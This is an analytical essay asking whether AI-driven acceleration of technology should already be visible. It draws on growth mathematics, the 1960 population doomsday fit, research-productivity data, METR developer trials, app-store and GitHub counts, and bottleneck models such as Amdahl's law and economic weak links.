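# Should an AI-driven acceleration already be visible in new technology, and what would show it?

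## What it would mean for technology to accelerate

Transformative AI is AI that changes the rate of economic or technical progress about as much as the industrial revolution did, or more. If AI is becoming transformative, inventions and discoveries should at some point arrive much faster than they used to. Has this change begun, and if not, why not? The answer depends on what one counts. Test scores measure the abilities of AI models, while technology output consists of the new results, inventions and improved products that appear in a given period. Models can improve for years before technology output increases.

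The question is pressing now because of AI's recent progress in mathematics. In The Korea Times' *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at Yale, writes that OpenAI's models solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. Only three years earlier, he says, the company had described its models as good at grade-school mathematics. He accepts that progress in mathematics has been rapid but suspects that it may not extend far beyond that field.

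People often use "acceleration" for three different claims, which need different evidence. The most modest is that output is rising faster in one field. A broader one is that this is happening in many fields at once, including those, like medicine, where an experiment can take years. The strongest is that growth keeps speeding up because more output improves the means of producing output. Only this last claim describes a singularity. In the strict mathematical case, the quantity reaches infinity at a finite date. No real quantity can do that, so the useful part of the idea is the pattern of growth leading up to that date.

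"Singularity" popularly refers to one specific mechanism. *The Singularity is not coming* (2012), an essay by the AI researcher François Chollet that argues against the idea, describes it as a smarter-than-human AI repeatedly improving its own design in a runaway loop. "Takeoff" is a looser term for the period in which AI moves progress from its old rate to a much faster one, which could then hold steady. If AI tripled the pace of discovery in every science and the pace then stayed there, that would be a takeoff by any reasonable standard, but not a singularity.

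### The arithmetic of doubling

What separates growth that is merely fast from growth that feeds on itself is the doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double. In exponential growth it is constant. Write y for the quantity and k for a fixed number; exponential growth then obeys dy/dt = k·y. Feedback raises the exponent:

dy/dt = k·y^(1+e), with e above 0.

Dividing both sides by y gives the growth rate, k·y^e. Each time y doubles, the growth rate rises by a factor of 2^e, so each doubling takes 2^(−e) times as long as the one before. These shrinking intervals add up to a finite total, equal to the first doubling time divided by 1 − 2^(−e).

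If e = 1 and the first doubling takes 10 years, the next takes 5 years, then 2.5, then 1.25, and the curve reaches infinity at year 20. This is hyperbolic growth. With much weaker feedback, such as e = 0.1, the doublings take 10 years, 9.3, 8.7 and so on, and the curve reaches infinity at about year 149. That is also a singularity mathematically, but a great deal could interrupt the growth in a century and a half.

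The early part of such a curve is hard to tell from an exponential. Here are the e = 1 curve and an ordinary exponential with the same first doubling, both starting at 1:

| Year | Hyperbolic growth (e = 1) | Exponential growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.33 | 1.41 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 15 | 4.00 | 2.83 |
| 17.5 | 8.00 | 3.36 |
| 19 | 20.00 | 3.73 |

For the first decade the hyperbola is the lower of the two curves, but never by more than 6 percent. Anyone whose measurements scatter by a few percent could be halfway to the singularity and still be unable to tell which curve they were on. By year 15 the hyperbola is 41 percent higher, and by year 19 it is five times as high. This makes early warning much harder, and is one reason statistical tests for a change of slope need long or very clean series.

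### The population forecast of 1960

The oldest forecast of this kind to give a date was about human population. In *Doomsday*, published in *Science*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) proposed that human population growth might speed up as the population grows. All three worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois. Population biologists usually assumed that crowding slows growth, as when fruit flies in a milk bottle multiply, compete for food and level off. The three argued that humans might differ because people communicate and can form coalitions against nature, so more people would mean better ways of living and faster growth per head. They let the growth rate rise with a power of the population and fitted the resulting curve to 24 estimates of world population covering about two thousand years.

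The fit was N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99, where N is the number of people and t the calendar year. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, writes the underlying model as the feedback equation above, with an exponent e of about 1, so each doubling takes about half of the time remaining before the singular date, 2026.87. The population estimates scattered around the curve by roughly 7 percent, and the singular date had a margin of error of 5.5 years either way. The date does fall in mid-November 2026, but Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, points out that Friday the 13th was chosen as a joke, because it was von Foerster's birthday.

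According to TIME, von Foerster used the equation to show that a population growing at an accelerating rate is headed for trouble, and to argue for birth control. He did not expect the population to become infinite. The paper ends by proposing a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to hold the population at a chosen level. In *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, MacEachern concludes from von Foerster's archive that he was enjoying a deadpan performance. MacEachern also reads the article as a model of cybernetics, the science of self-regulating systems. On his reading, a species that can organise to overcome famine and disease should also deliberately regulate its numbers.

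The formula forecast population well for thirty years. Counting from 1960, it predicted one doubling by about 1994, to some 5.6 billion people, and that doubling came on time. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists his September 1987 note in *Science*, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms reports that the population was still ahead of the formula in 1994, while International Business Times UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) dates the start of the shortfall to around 1993. The formula predicted the next doubling by about 2010, but it has not happened. United Nations estimates, which dpa-AFX's *Die Weltbevölkerung wächst* reported in July 2026, give about 8.3 billion people.

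Total population, though, was a late indicator. Our World in Data's *Global population growth peaked six decades ago* puts the highest growth rate at 2.3 percent a year, in 1963. The formula needed only about 1.6 percent that year, so the population ran ahead of it for a time. But a hyperbola requires the growth rate to keep rising. By 1984 the formula needed more than 2.3 percent, faster than humanity had ever grown, and by 2020 it needed about 14 percent, while the actual rate was below 1 percent. The loop had therefore stopped strengthening within a few years of the paper's publication, but someone who watched only the total would have kept believing in it until the 1990s. Joel Cohen, a mathematician and biologist who studies human population, told *Popular Science* that von Foerster's picture was correct just as it ceased to be correct, as the Slovene article *Konec sveta bo nastopil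 13. novembra 2026* reports. Counts of theorems or patents can mislead in the same way today, because a series can run ahead of an explosive curve after the process behind it has changed.

The population stopped following the curve because people began to have fewer children. The global average fell from four children per woman in the mid-1970s to about 2.2 now, according to the demographer Frank Swiaczny, quoted by dpa-AFX. ČT24's *V pátek skončí svět, spočítali v 60. letech vědci v Science* lists the usual causes: family planning, schooling for women, contraception, the cost of raising children in cities, and lower child mortality, which meant parents no longer needed many births to be sure of surviving children. Food and technology had not run out, but better living conditions no longer led to more births.

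Yakovenko gives a more abstract reason. In hyperbolic growth, the characteristic growth time always equals the time left before the singularity, so it must eventually become shorter than a human life, and he argues that a human population cannot grow that fast. He supports this with an analogy to turbulence in physics. The demographers' account seems better founded, because they can point to the births that did not occur, but his argument is useful more generally. A feedback loop cannot run faster than its slowest step, which in a population is raising a child.

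Yakovenko also shows that the 1960 fit combined at least two growth regimes, with a break between them, into a single law. If growth is hyperbolic with e = 1, a plot of 1/N against time is a straight line falling to zero. The world's population follows such a line only from the 18th century to about 2000. From 10,000 to 3000 BCE, growth was close to exponential, with the population roughly tripling every three thousand years. Growth then sped up gradually until about 1700, when it became four times as fast, which Yakovenko attributes to the industrial revolution and fossil fuels.

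The fitted dates are also a reason for caution. Yakovenko's line reaches zero in 2030. In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, Johansen and Sornette found that both population and economic output had grown faster than exponentially for most of known history, and they put the singularity for both at 2052, give or take ten years. That range does not overlap with the one from 1960. Small changes in the data or the method move the date by decades, so I would not put much weight on a singularity date obtained by extending any curve.

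In Alexander's (2019) reading in *1960*, more people produced more technology, which supported more people, until population growth slowed and the loop broke. He suggests that AI might restore the loop, because money could then buy more research labor without more births.

### Why steady progress already takes growing effort

More researchers would not automatically mean faster progress, because the same amount of research now buys less than it did. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, split growth into two factors:

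growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers.

Research productivity is the rate of technical improvement per unit of research effort. The best-known case in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. That pace, around 35 percent a year, held for nearly half a century. But it took more than 18 times as many researchers to achieve a doubling at the end of the period as in the early 1970s, so research productivity fell by about 6.8 percent a year.

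Research productivity also fell outside the chip industry, by about 5 percent a year for crop yields and at a similar rate for gains in survival from cancer and heart disease. Bloom and colleagues found a decline across the whole economy too, where new lines of technology could have offset the exhaustion of old ones, as electricity followed steam. They used total factor productivity, the part of economic output that measured labour and capital do not explain. Since the 1930s, American research effort had risen 23-fold and research productivity had fallen 41-fold. Research productivity rose slightly during the information technology boom of the 1990s, but no takeoff followed and the decline resumed.

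Some economists dispute the word "harder" in the title "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" Bloom and colleagues count an idea as a fixed percentage improvement, and they concede that a more accurate title might have asked whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. An OECD essay on agriculture describes the disagreement in terms of crop yields: constant research effort produced constant absolute gains but falling percentage growth. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* makes a similar complaint about chips, whose density had doubled about 25 times since the early 1970s. It disputes the assumption that going from 32 million to 64 million times the original density should take no more people than the first doubling did.

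The complaint is fair. The 18-fold increase is spread over twenty-odd doublings, so each doubling took roughly 14 percent more researchers than the one before. But percentage growth is the right measure for the question of a singularity, because a singularity requires each doubling to take less time than the last. With a fixed research staff, chip doublings would have taken 2 years, then about 2.3, then 2.6, which corresponds to an e of about −0.2 in the growth equation.

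By this rough estimate, if the human staff stayed constant, AI would need to raise effective research effort by about 14 percent with every doubling of chip density just to keep the doublings at two years. Any further increase would shorten them. If the extra effort came from the better chips themselves, e would be above zero and each improvement would speed up the next. The calculation assumes that difficulty depends only on the density already reached, which is surely too simple, but it shows that e is the strength of the feedback minus the rate at which problems get harder. The same difference, calculated for software alone, determines whether AI could improve itself explosively on a fixed stock of chips.

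A single improvement in research tools would speed up progress only temporarily. Suppose an AI tool doubled what every chip researcher gets done and then stopped improving. At the historical rate of decline in research productivity, the gain would be gone in about ten years, and probably sooner, since faster progress reaches the harder problems earlier. Chips would still be better than they would have been without the tool, but they would no longer be improving faster.

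Chollet argued in 2012 that growing difficulty always ends up slowing progress. He simulated a field with a finite stock of discoveries of random value and difficulty, in which each researcher takes the best that remain. The first researcher's impact averaged 801 points, the second's 310 and the third's 246. He concluded that a self-improving AI would stagnate unless it received exponentially more computing power. He acknowledged having no data, and the conclusion follows largely from his assumption that impact shrinks by a constant factor. A finite stock of discoveries guarantees that any explosion ends, but it gives little indication of how far the explosion would go first. Chollet allows that progress could be exponential at the start.

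A VoxEU column on the Bloom findings grants that AI might make ideas easy to find for decades, but treats history as the safer guide, which suggests that progress needs large increases in research effort. That history is a sound reason to doubt that ideas will become easy to find, but a weaker reason to doubt acceleration, because AI could supply the extra effort. The column's figures end in 2014 and cover a period when nearly all research effort had to come from people.

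AI could contribute substantially to research even while economic growth stays constant. In the 2020 version of the paper, Bloom and colleagues calculated that the United States must double its research effort every 13 years to keep income per person growing at a constant rate. If the number of human researchers stopped rising, AI could double the country's research effort over 13 years without changing the growth rate.

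## The view that an acceleration should be visible by now and is missing

The simplest case against an AI takeoff rests on comparing claims about AI tools with public counts of output. If the tools multiply what people produce, and millions of people use them, total output should rise steeply. Much of that output is public, so anyone can check. If there is no such rise, the claims must be false or greatly exaggerated.

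In March 2025, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, said that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months, according to Michigan Public's *Tech CEOs say the era of 'code by AI' is here* (2025). The same year, OSnews' *Vibecoding* described "the most widespread adoption one could imagine". Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) measured lower use in *Who is using AI to code?*. They trained a classifier to recognise AI-written Python functions, and estimated that AI wrote 29 percent of such functions in the United States, the leading country.

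### Science as a whole, and discoveries by AI

In a 2012 essay, Chollet argued that science progresses linearly even though the effort behind it grows exponentially. By his figures, the number of scientists doubled about every 50 years from 1500 to 1900, then grew about tenfold every 50 years. Yet he judged that physics had advanced no more between 1940 and 1990 than between 1890 and 1940. Computers had become a million times faster since 1960, but most of the best algorithms still dated from the 1960s and 1970s. He dismissed the exponential growth in patents because a patent count measures how many people work in a field rather than how fast it advances.

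New fields give researchers new easy discoveries to make, but Chollet thought that new fields also become harder to find, and that researchers therefore open them only at a steady rate even as their effort grows.

These are one scientist's impressions, since there is no agreed unit for how well people understand physics. But if he is right, the lack of an acceleration is not evidence that AI tools are weak, because growing difficulty could offset the extra effort they supply. A lasting jump in the pace of discovery in an old field, where the easy discoveries were made long ago, would count against his view.

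In an interview, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel asked a scientist the narrower question of why language models, which he said have memorised nearly all of human knowledge, had not made a single new connection that led to a discovery. He argued that even a moderately intelligent person who knew that much would notice when two facts about symptoms pointed to a cure. The economist Tyler Cowen quoted the question in *Dwarkesh's Question* (Marginal Revolution, February 2025). Two years earlier, Cowen had quipped that the models probably had made discoveries and nobody had asked them. He was now less sure, and Patel had told him that there had been no good answers.

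Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, made the same observation and offered a reason. The usual tests reward models for answering closed questions correctly, but he thinks breakthroughs come from asking new questions and doubting accepted ideas. RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years* (2025) predicted that experts would struggle even to agree on what counts as a discovery by an AI.

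One clear case is enough to answer Patel's question. *The human voice* (Sloan, 2026) notes that in November 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the prime numbers, which he had found with the help of AI. This answers the question as Patel phrased it, but he expected cures to follow from facts already in the medical literature, and a proof in mathematics does not show that models can find those. His observation described the models of early 2025 fairly but predicted poorly what later models would do.

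### Measuring programmers directly

Software is a better test than science, because a program can reach the public within days and several large sites count new ones. The first hard evidence that the tools were weak came from METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. In its first trial, from February to June 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, although the developers believed it had made them about 20 percent faster.

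The mistaken belief may have been more damaging than the slowdown, since many claims of huge gains rested on users' own impressions. Mike Judge, a programmer and early enthusiast, read the study and tried the method on himself, as he reports in *Where's the Shovelware?* (2025). For six weeks, he flipped a coin before each task to decide whether to use AI. His median slowdown with AI was 21 percent, but he calculated that he would need four more months of data to establish even whether it slowed him down or sped him up. He did feel able to rule out a doubling of his speed, because an effect that large would already have been obvious.

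METR started a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. The developers submitted more than 800 tasks. METR reports the new estimates as speedups, with minus signs meaning that tasks took less time, and Dubach reads them the same way.

| Group | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
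| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new intervals include zero, so the second trial does not establish that AI helped. It also rules out the largest claims, at least for the tasks in it. Cutting task time by 18 percent lets a developer do about 1.2 times as much work in an hour, and even a 38 percent cut gives only 1.6 times as much.

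METR considers the new data unreliable, and the estimates probably too low, because some developers and tasks were missing from the trial. More developers than before refused to do half of their work without AI, so the trial lost some of the keenest AI users. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off. Among those surveyed, 30 to 50 percent held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without, so the trial could not measure what would be a tenfold speedup. Timing the work also became difficult because developers worked on something else while AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) were running.

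*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a reanalysis, estimates a speedup of about 20 percent after making a deliberately generous allowance for the missing tasks and developers. Because it extrapolates from effects inside the trial, it may still miss the extreme cases outside it. A refusal to work without AI is only weak evidence of a large benefit, though, since the developers in the first trial also thought the tools were helping them.

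### The missing flood of software

Judge's main argument, which did not depend on his own speed, was that if so many programmers had become so productive, there should be a flood of "shovelware", low-quality software released in bulk. He expected to see "10,000 Tetris clones on Steam", the large online shop for PC games. He looked at new iPhone apps, Android apps, Steam games, web domain registrations and public repositories (each holding the files of one project) on GitHub, the main site where programmers store and share code. The charts were flat at best, and he concluded that "Nobody is shipping more than before." He allowed that the tools might improve one day, but in a passage that marco quotes in *Why aren’t you using AI to get rich?*, he wanted objective proof of an effect on finished software.

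Searls, in *I've got your shovelware right here*, replied that much of Judge's data stopped around March or April 2025, just as coding agents became useful. He had recently built a small program with about three hours of his own attention. Writing it by hand would have taken weeks, and he would not have bothered. This one case is enough to show that the tools work, as Searls thought, but it does not show how common such cases are. Searls himself believed that few programmers were using agents yet. He had spoken to a manager whose team had unlimited use of Anthropic's models, and none of the developers had used the account in August.

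Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found that the number of new public repositories on GitHub grew along a roughly straight line from 2019 through 2024, then rose above that line around early 2025. The data in Judge's charts ended too early to include more than a few months of the new trend.

The App Store changed even more visibly. The Information, using estimates from the analytics firm Sensor Tower, reported that the number of new apps fell by 48 percent between 2016 and 2024. It rose by 30 percent in 2025, and in the first quarter of 2026 it reached 235,800, up 84 percent on a year earlier. The Star's *‘Vibecoded’ apps are flooding the App Store. Is that good for Apple?* (2026) reports about 560,000 new apps in the first half of 2026, double the number in the same period of 2025. Together these figures imply about 324,000 new apps in the second quarter,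 about 2.1 times as many as in the same quarter of 2025, so year-on-year growth was still increasing.

Sensor Tower works from incomplete data, as MacStories' *App Store Chaos* (2026) warns, but Demirer and colleagues tracked the store independently and saw much the same thing. By their count, monthly releases went from between 30,000 and 50,000 before the surge to about 100,000 in April 2026. The other shops they followed moved less evenly:

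- New Android apps had been declining for years, to about 42,000 a month in January 2025, and recovered to about 60,000 in 2026. That is still only half the level of mid-2020.
- New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to about 13,000, and the rise began in 2024, before agents were in wide use.
- SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, showed no acceleration.

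Steam received 19,112 new games in 2025, according to Jacobs (2025), in *Nearly half of the 19,000 games released on Steam this year*.

Others who looked for a surge in new software also found signs of it only later. In *So where are all the AI apps?*, Gallagher and Dimmendaal (2026) reported on March 12, 2026 that the release of ChatGPT had no obvious effect on the number of new packages on PyPI, the central public collection of Python packages. In April they added a note that more than 25,000 new packages had appeared in March, nearly double the figure for March 2025. Santo (2026), in *The shovelware cometh*, had found Judge's question compelling in September 2025, but by February 2026 he expected the surge because posts presenting new projects on the programmers' forum Hacker News had more than doubled in a year.

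The steepest rise is in coding activity. Under30CEO's *Agentic Coding Boom* (2026) gives GitHub's totals for three successive years, the last ending in September 2026. The totals cover commits (saved sets of changes), pushes (uploads of commits to GitHub) and merged pull requests (proposed changes that a project has accepted).

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits | 10.0 billion | 12.9 billion | 34.3 billion |
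| Pushes | 5.2 billion | 6.7 billion | 17.9 billion |
| Merged pull requests | 402 million | 538 million | 1.3 billion |

Commits grew by 29 percent in 2025 and by 166 percent in 2026. Agents started more than 40 percent of pull requests in September 2026, up from 17 percent in March, according to @IT's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは* (2026). By September, projects merged 90 percent of pull requests with agent involvement within two weeks, compared with about 86 percent of the rest.

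Some widely repeated GitHub figures are misleading. In April 2026, DonanımHaber's *Yapay zeka tsunamisi GitHub’ı vurdu* (2026) reported that commits were heading for 14 billion that year, a 14-fold increase. The comparison seems to use the roughly 1 billion commits in GitHub's 2025 report. @IT's *「Pythonを抜いた」 いま最も使用されている言語とは GitHubの年次調査「Octoverse 2025」* (2025) explains that the report's activity figures generally cover only public repositories. Compared with the 12.9 billion in the table, 14 billion would have been a rise of about a tenth.

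The monthly figures also need care, because they probably do not all measure the same thing. Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code* (2026) gives 1.4 billion commits in April, 2.9 billion in August and 7.4 billion in September. If commits never fell from one month to the next, the twelve months would add up to less than 29 billion, well short of the 34.3 billion total. The jump between August and September in particular may not be real. Comparisons with the same month a year earlier look safer. *AI coding boom puts pressure on infrastructure as platforms expand capacity* (Kumari, 2026) reports that September had more than five times as many commits and nearly four times as many merges as a year earlier.

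### More software or better software

New app releases have surged, but it is less clear that software is improving faster. Birchtree (2026) points out that releases are only returning to their level of ten years ago. He puts new apps in 2016 at 1.1 million, while Sensor Tower estimates 890,000. On either figure, developers once released apps at about this rate without help from AI. The number of releases alone is therefore weak evidence that technology is advancing faster, although coding agents are the obvious explanation for such a sharp reversal after years of decline.

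People are not using much more software. The Star reports that App Store downloads grew by 3 percent in 2025 and by 2 percent in the first half of 2026, while the number of new apps doubled. Demirer and colleagues found that the total use of each month's new apps in their first three months was flat or falling on iOS, Android and Chrome. The share of new iOS apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79 to 86 percent, and the share of Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18 to 31 percent.

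Their data on individual programmers show where the gains shrink. They followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers and compared those who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers a year earlier. The estimates below are for developers who had adopted all three generations of tools: automatic code completion, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone.

| Output | Multiple of the level before AI |
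|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 17.3 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Repositories worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

People may adopt new tools when they are about to be busy anyway, which would exaggerate the measured effect of AI tools. To check, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on Docker, a popular programming tool without AI. Commits rose by only about 23 percent in the long run after people adopted Docker, so most of the AI effect on commits is probably real. The effect on releases is small because people still have to review, test and publish the code the AI tools generate.

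A 30 percent gain in releases per developer cannot by itself double the number of new apps, so many of the extra apps probably come from people who would otherwise have published nothing. The Star describes Marco Pérez, a software engineer in Chicago who had never made a mobile app before. His first took about seven weeks and has had 1,300 downloads, and his second took about a week and has had 20,000.

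Demirer and colleagues conclude that the additional apps have brought consumers little benefit, whether through big hits, niche products or better matches to individual tastes. They cannot tell whether the new apps are poor or users do not find them. Their conclusion about consumer benefit seems somewhat too strong, because a program written for personal use can be valuable even if nobody downloads it, and the study leaves out the software that companies build for themselves.

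Gallagher and Dimmendaal tried to account for quality by looking only at the 15,000 most downloaded Python packages. New packages received more updates in their first year than they used to, but that trend began in 2019, before modern AI coding tools. The only large change was in popular packages about AI, which had a median of 21 to 26 releases in their first year, compared with about 10 for other popular packages. People who build AI tools may be better at using them, or investors may be paying for more work on such packages. The data do not separate these two explanations, and they end before the surge of 2026.

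Chollet's objection to patent counts also applies to counts of apps and commits. They measure activity, which can double while the software people rely on improves no faster than before. The surge does show that software has become much cheaper to make, which is a real technical change, but a smaller one than the doubling of app numbers suggests.

### What a sound version of the argument needs

Judge's reasoning was sound against the claims he had in mind. If AI had made most programmers even twice as productive by 2023, his charts would almost certainly have shown it by April 2025. But the charts were weak evidence against a more modest claim. Total output should rise by roughly the share of producers who use a tool multiplied by the increase in each user's finished output. If a quarter of developers use agents and each then makes 20 percent more releases, total releases rise by 5 percent,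 and only after the agents have been in use for some months. That rise would be too small to notice in a chart of monthly app releases.

Missing output counts against a claim about AI only if the claim says how large the effect should be and how soon it should appear. This applies to enthusiasts as much as sceptics, because a forecast whose deadline can always be extended can never be proved wrong. Amodei's forecast had a deadline, and it probably failed for programmers in general, since agents were starting a little over 40 percent of pull requests on GitHub about a year after that deadline.

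The number of new apps has already risen, so an argument that the acceleration is missing from software now has to be about use and upkeep. If AI is making software better as well as cheaper, and the effect takes two years to show after coding agents spread in 2025, then the apps released in 2027 should together get clearly more use in their first three months than those of 2024, perhaps a quarter more. The share of new apps that almost nobody uses should stop rising. Popular packages unrelated to AI should start to receive more updates as they age, rather than fewer as they have until now. If new apps keep appearing in large numbers through 2027 and none of this happens, sceptics will have a strong case that AI has mostly produced more software of the same kind.

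Even then the case would not be conclusive, because people have limited time to spend on apps. Software could become much better while total use stayed flat. The improvement would show up in programs that fail less often, run faster or do things no earlier program could.

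## The view that inventions lag behind intelligence

Many people who expect AI to change the world did not expect a rush of inventions by now. They argue that thinking is only one step in making a new drug or engine, and that the other steps take as long as they did before. A bottleneck is a step that AI does not speed up and that therefore limits the speed of the whole process. Where bottlenecks dominate, a lack of new inventions is weak evidence about how powerful AI is.

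### How one slow step limits the rest

Suppose that thinking takes up a share s of the time a project needs, and that AI makes the thinking k times faster. The thinking then takes s/k of the old total, the rest still takes 1 − s, and the whole project goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k).

Engineers know this as Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who applied the idea to programs running on several processors at once.

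In a field that is 90 percent thinking, a 100-week project has 90 weeks of thinking and 10 of other work. If AI makes the thinking 100 times faster, the 90 weeks shrink to 0.9 and the project takes 10.9 weeks, about 9 times faster than before. Making the thinking another ten times faster would save less than one more week. Thinking is a much smaller share of drug development. In a ten-year programme with two years of thinking, eight years of experiments and trials remain however good the AI is, so the programme can become at most 1.25 times faster.

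| Share of time spent thinking | Thinking 2 times faster | 10 times | 100 times | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 90% | 1.82 | 5.26 | 9.17 | 10 |

In the 20 percent row, most of the possible gain has arrived by the time AI makes thinking ten times faster. Even vastly better models after that would barely shorten drug programmes further. The gain would also take years to appear, because even if AI had instantly done all the thinking for a programme that began in January 2025, the drug would not reach patients until January 2033.

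The formula gives the time one project takes, not the number of inventions that appear each year. If AI helped laboratories choose better candidates, so that twice as many drugs passed their trials, output would double without any trial getting shorter. Laboratories could also run ten times as many programmes side by side and finish ten times as many drugs eight years later, if they had the money and the patients. Mukunda, in The Korea Times, grants that AI might improve the hit rate in cancer research, but he thinks it cannot get around experiments on living systems that take years to respond.

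Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, divide research into four stages: finding a question, finding an idea, designing something to test, and testing it. They multiply the productivity of the four stages to get the productivity of science as a whole. This is much more hopeful than Amdahl's law, because a tenfold gain in one stage raises the total tenfold. Even so, they think experiments and clinical trials may hold back overall productivity for a long time. Multiplying makes sense where better thinking makes each test more likely to succeed, but Amdahl's law fits better where every project has to wait for its results. Drug research involves both, so Amdahl's law is a good guide to how soon new drugs could come but a poor guide to how many there might eventually be.

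Costs divide in much the same way as time. Mukunda's example in The Korea Times is the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. The historian Alex Wellerstein calculated that Los Alamos, the laboratory where many of the leading physicists worked, accounted for only 4 percent of the total cost of almost $2 billion. Plants in Tennessee and Washington that produced uranium and plutonium accounted for 80 percent. The project would therefore have cost nearly as much even if the work at Los Alamos had been free.

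This does show that a laboratory full of brilliant physicists could not have built the bomb without factories. But the 4 percent understates what thinking contributed, since scientists and engineers also had to work out how to run plants of a kind that had never existed. Work that takes up little of a project's budget can also be essential to its success. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, told Congress in 1945 that the bomb could not have been built without scientists, or by scientists alone.

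### Weak links in the economy

Economists apply the same reasoning to whole economies. Charles Jones, who co-wrote "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?", and his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti built the most detailed recent model in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). They treat production as a long list of essential tasks, which they call weak links because an unlimited supply of some cannot make up for a shortage of others.

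How tightly the weak links bind depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can replace another. Below 1, every task is essential. Suppose AI became infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of all costs, and nothing else changed. Output would then rise by a factor of

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)).

When σ is one half, the exponent is 1 and the result is 1/(1 − s), the same upper limit as in Amdahl's law, with cost in place of time. Jones and Tonetti calculate the gain for software, which is about 2 percent of the American economy, and for all work that people could do remotely on a computer, which they estimate at a third.

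| σ | Infinitely productive software | Infinitely productive cognitive work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.007 | 1.14 |
| 0.5 | 1.02 | 1.50 |
| 0.75 | 1.06 | 3.38 |

They favour a σ of 0.3, at which perfect automation of all cognitive work would raise output by a little under a fifth. The result depends heavily on this choice, as the table also shows that the same automation would more than triple output at 0.75. Economists have estimated σ from the past, when machines replaced people far less completely than they would in this scenario.

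These calculations leave out AI's effect on research, which matters most here. In the full model, automation produces new ideas, which make further automation possible. Jones and Tonetti run it with two rates of machine improvement. In the slow case, machines keep improving as they have across American private business, 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth rises only from 2 to 2.5 percent a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than under constant growth. In the fast case, machines throughout the economy improve as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 points a year faster than people. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need a person.

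If people had to do 5 percent of tasks forever, infinite productivity in the other 95 percent would raise output about 3.6-fold at σ = 0.3, and growth would then fall back to the rate at which people get better at the tasks left to them. In the slow case, though, growth looks the same for the next 75 years whether automation eventually becomes complete or stops short, much as the early part of a hyperbola looks like an exponential. Economists could not tell from growth figures during those decades whether an explosion was coming.

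The model carefully sets out why gains could be slow, but it is a shaky basis for predicting when they will come. To measure how many tasks industry had automated, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's research tool, a step they call heroic. When they halve its estimates of the automation rate, the minimum gap between how fast machines and people improve falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. They also mark the draft as preliminary.

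Others dispute the inputs more than the reasoning. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces most of the disagreement between economists and AI companies to how seriously each side takes weak links. The blogger Bayesian Investor, who had heard Jones speak, agrees with much of the talk but expects growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040 because he thinks automation will come earlier than Jones allows (*Weak links and limits to economic growth*, 2026). *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) holds that growth speeds up only once AI has automated the vast majority of the weak links, which is compatible with a very sudden acceleration if the last of them are automated at the same time.

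The economist Daron Acemoglu expects much less. Agrawal and colleagues quote his estimate that AI will raise American output by at most 0.9 percent over ten years. He left out any effect of AI on the process of science because he thought large advances of that sort were unlikely within the decade, so his estimate can't be used to judge whether inventions will speed up.

### Why factories waited for electricity

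Weak links also explain why a powerful technology can disappoint for decades after its invention. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a large machine learning conference in July, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2026) gives the example of electric power in factories. A steam-powered factory had one massive engine, which drove all the machines through gears and belts. At first, owners only replaced the steam engine with an electric one, and they gained little. The real advantage of electricity was that it could deliver power wherever a machine needed it, so engineers could lay out the factory around an assembly line. Learning to do this took 40 years and required new ways of training and hiring workers, as well as new labour laws.

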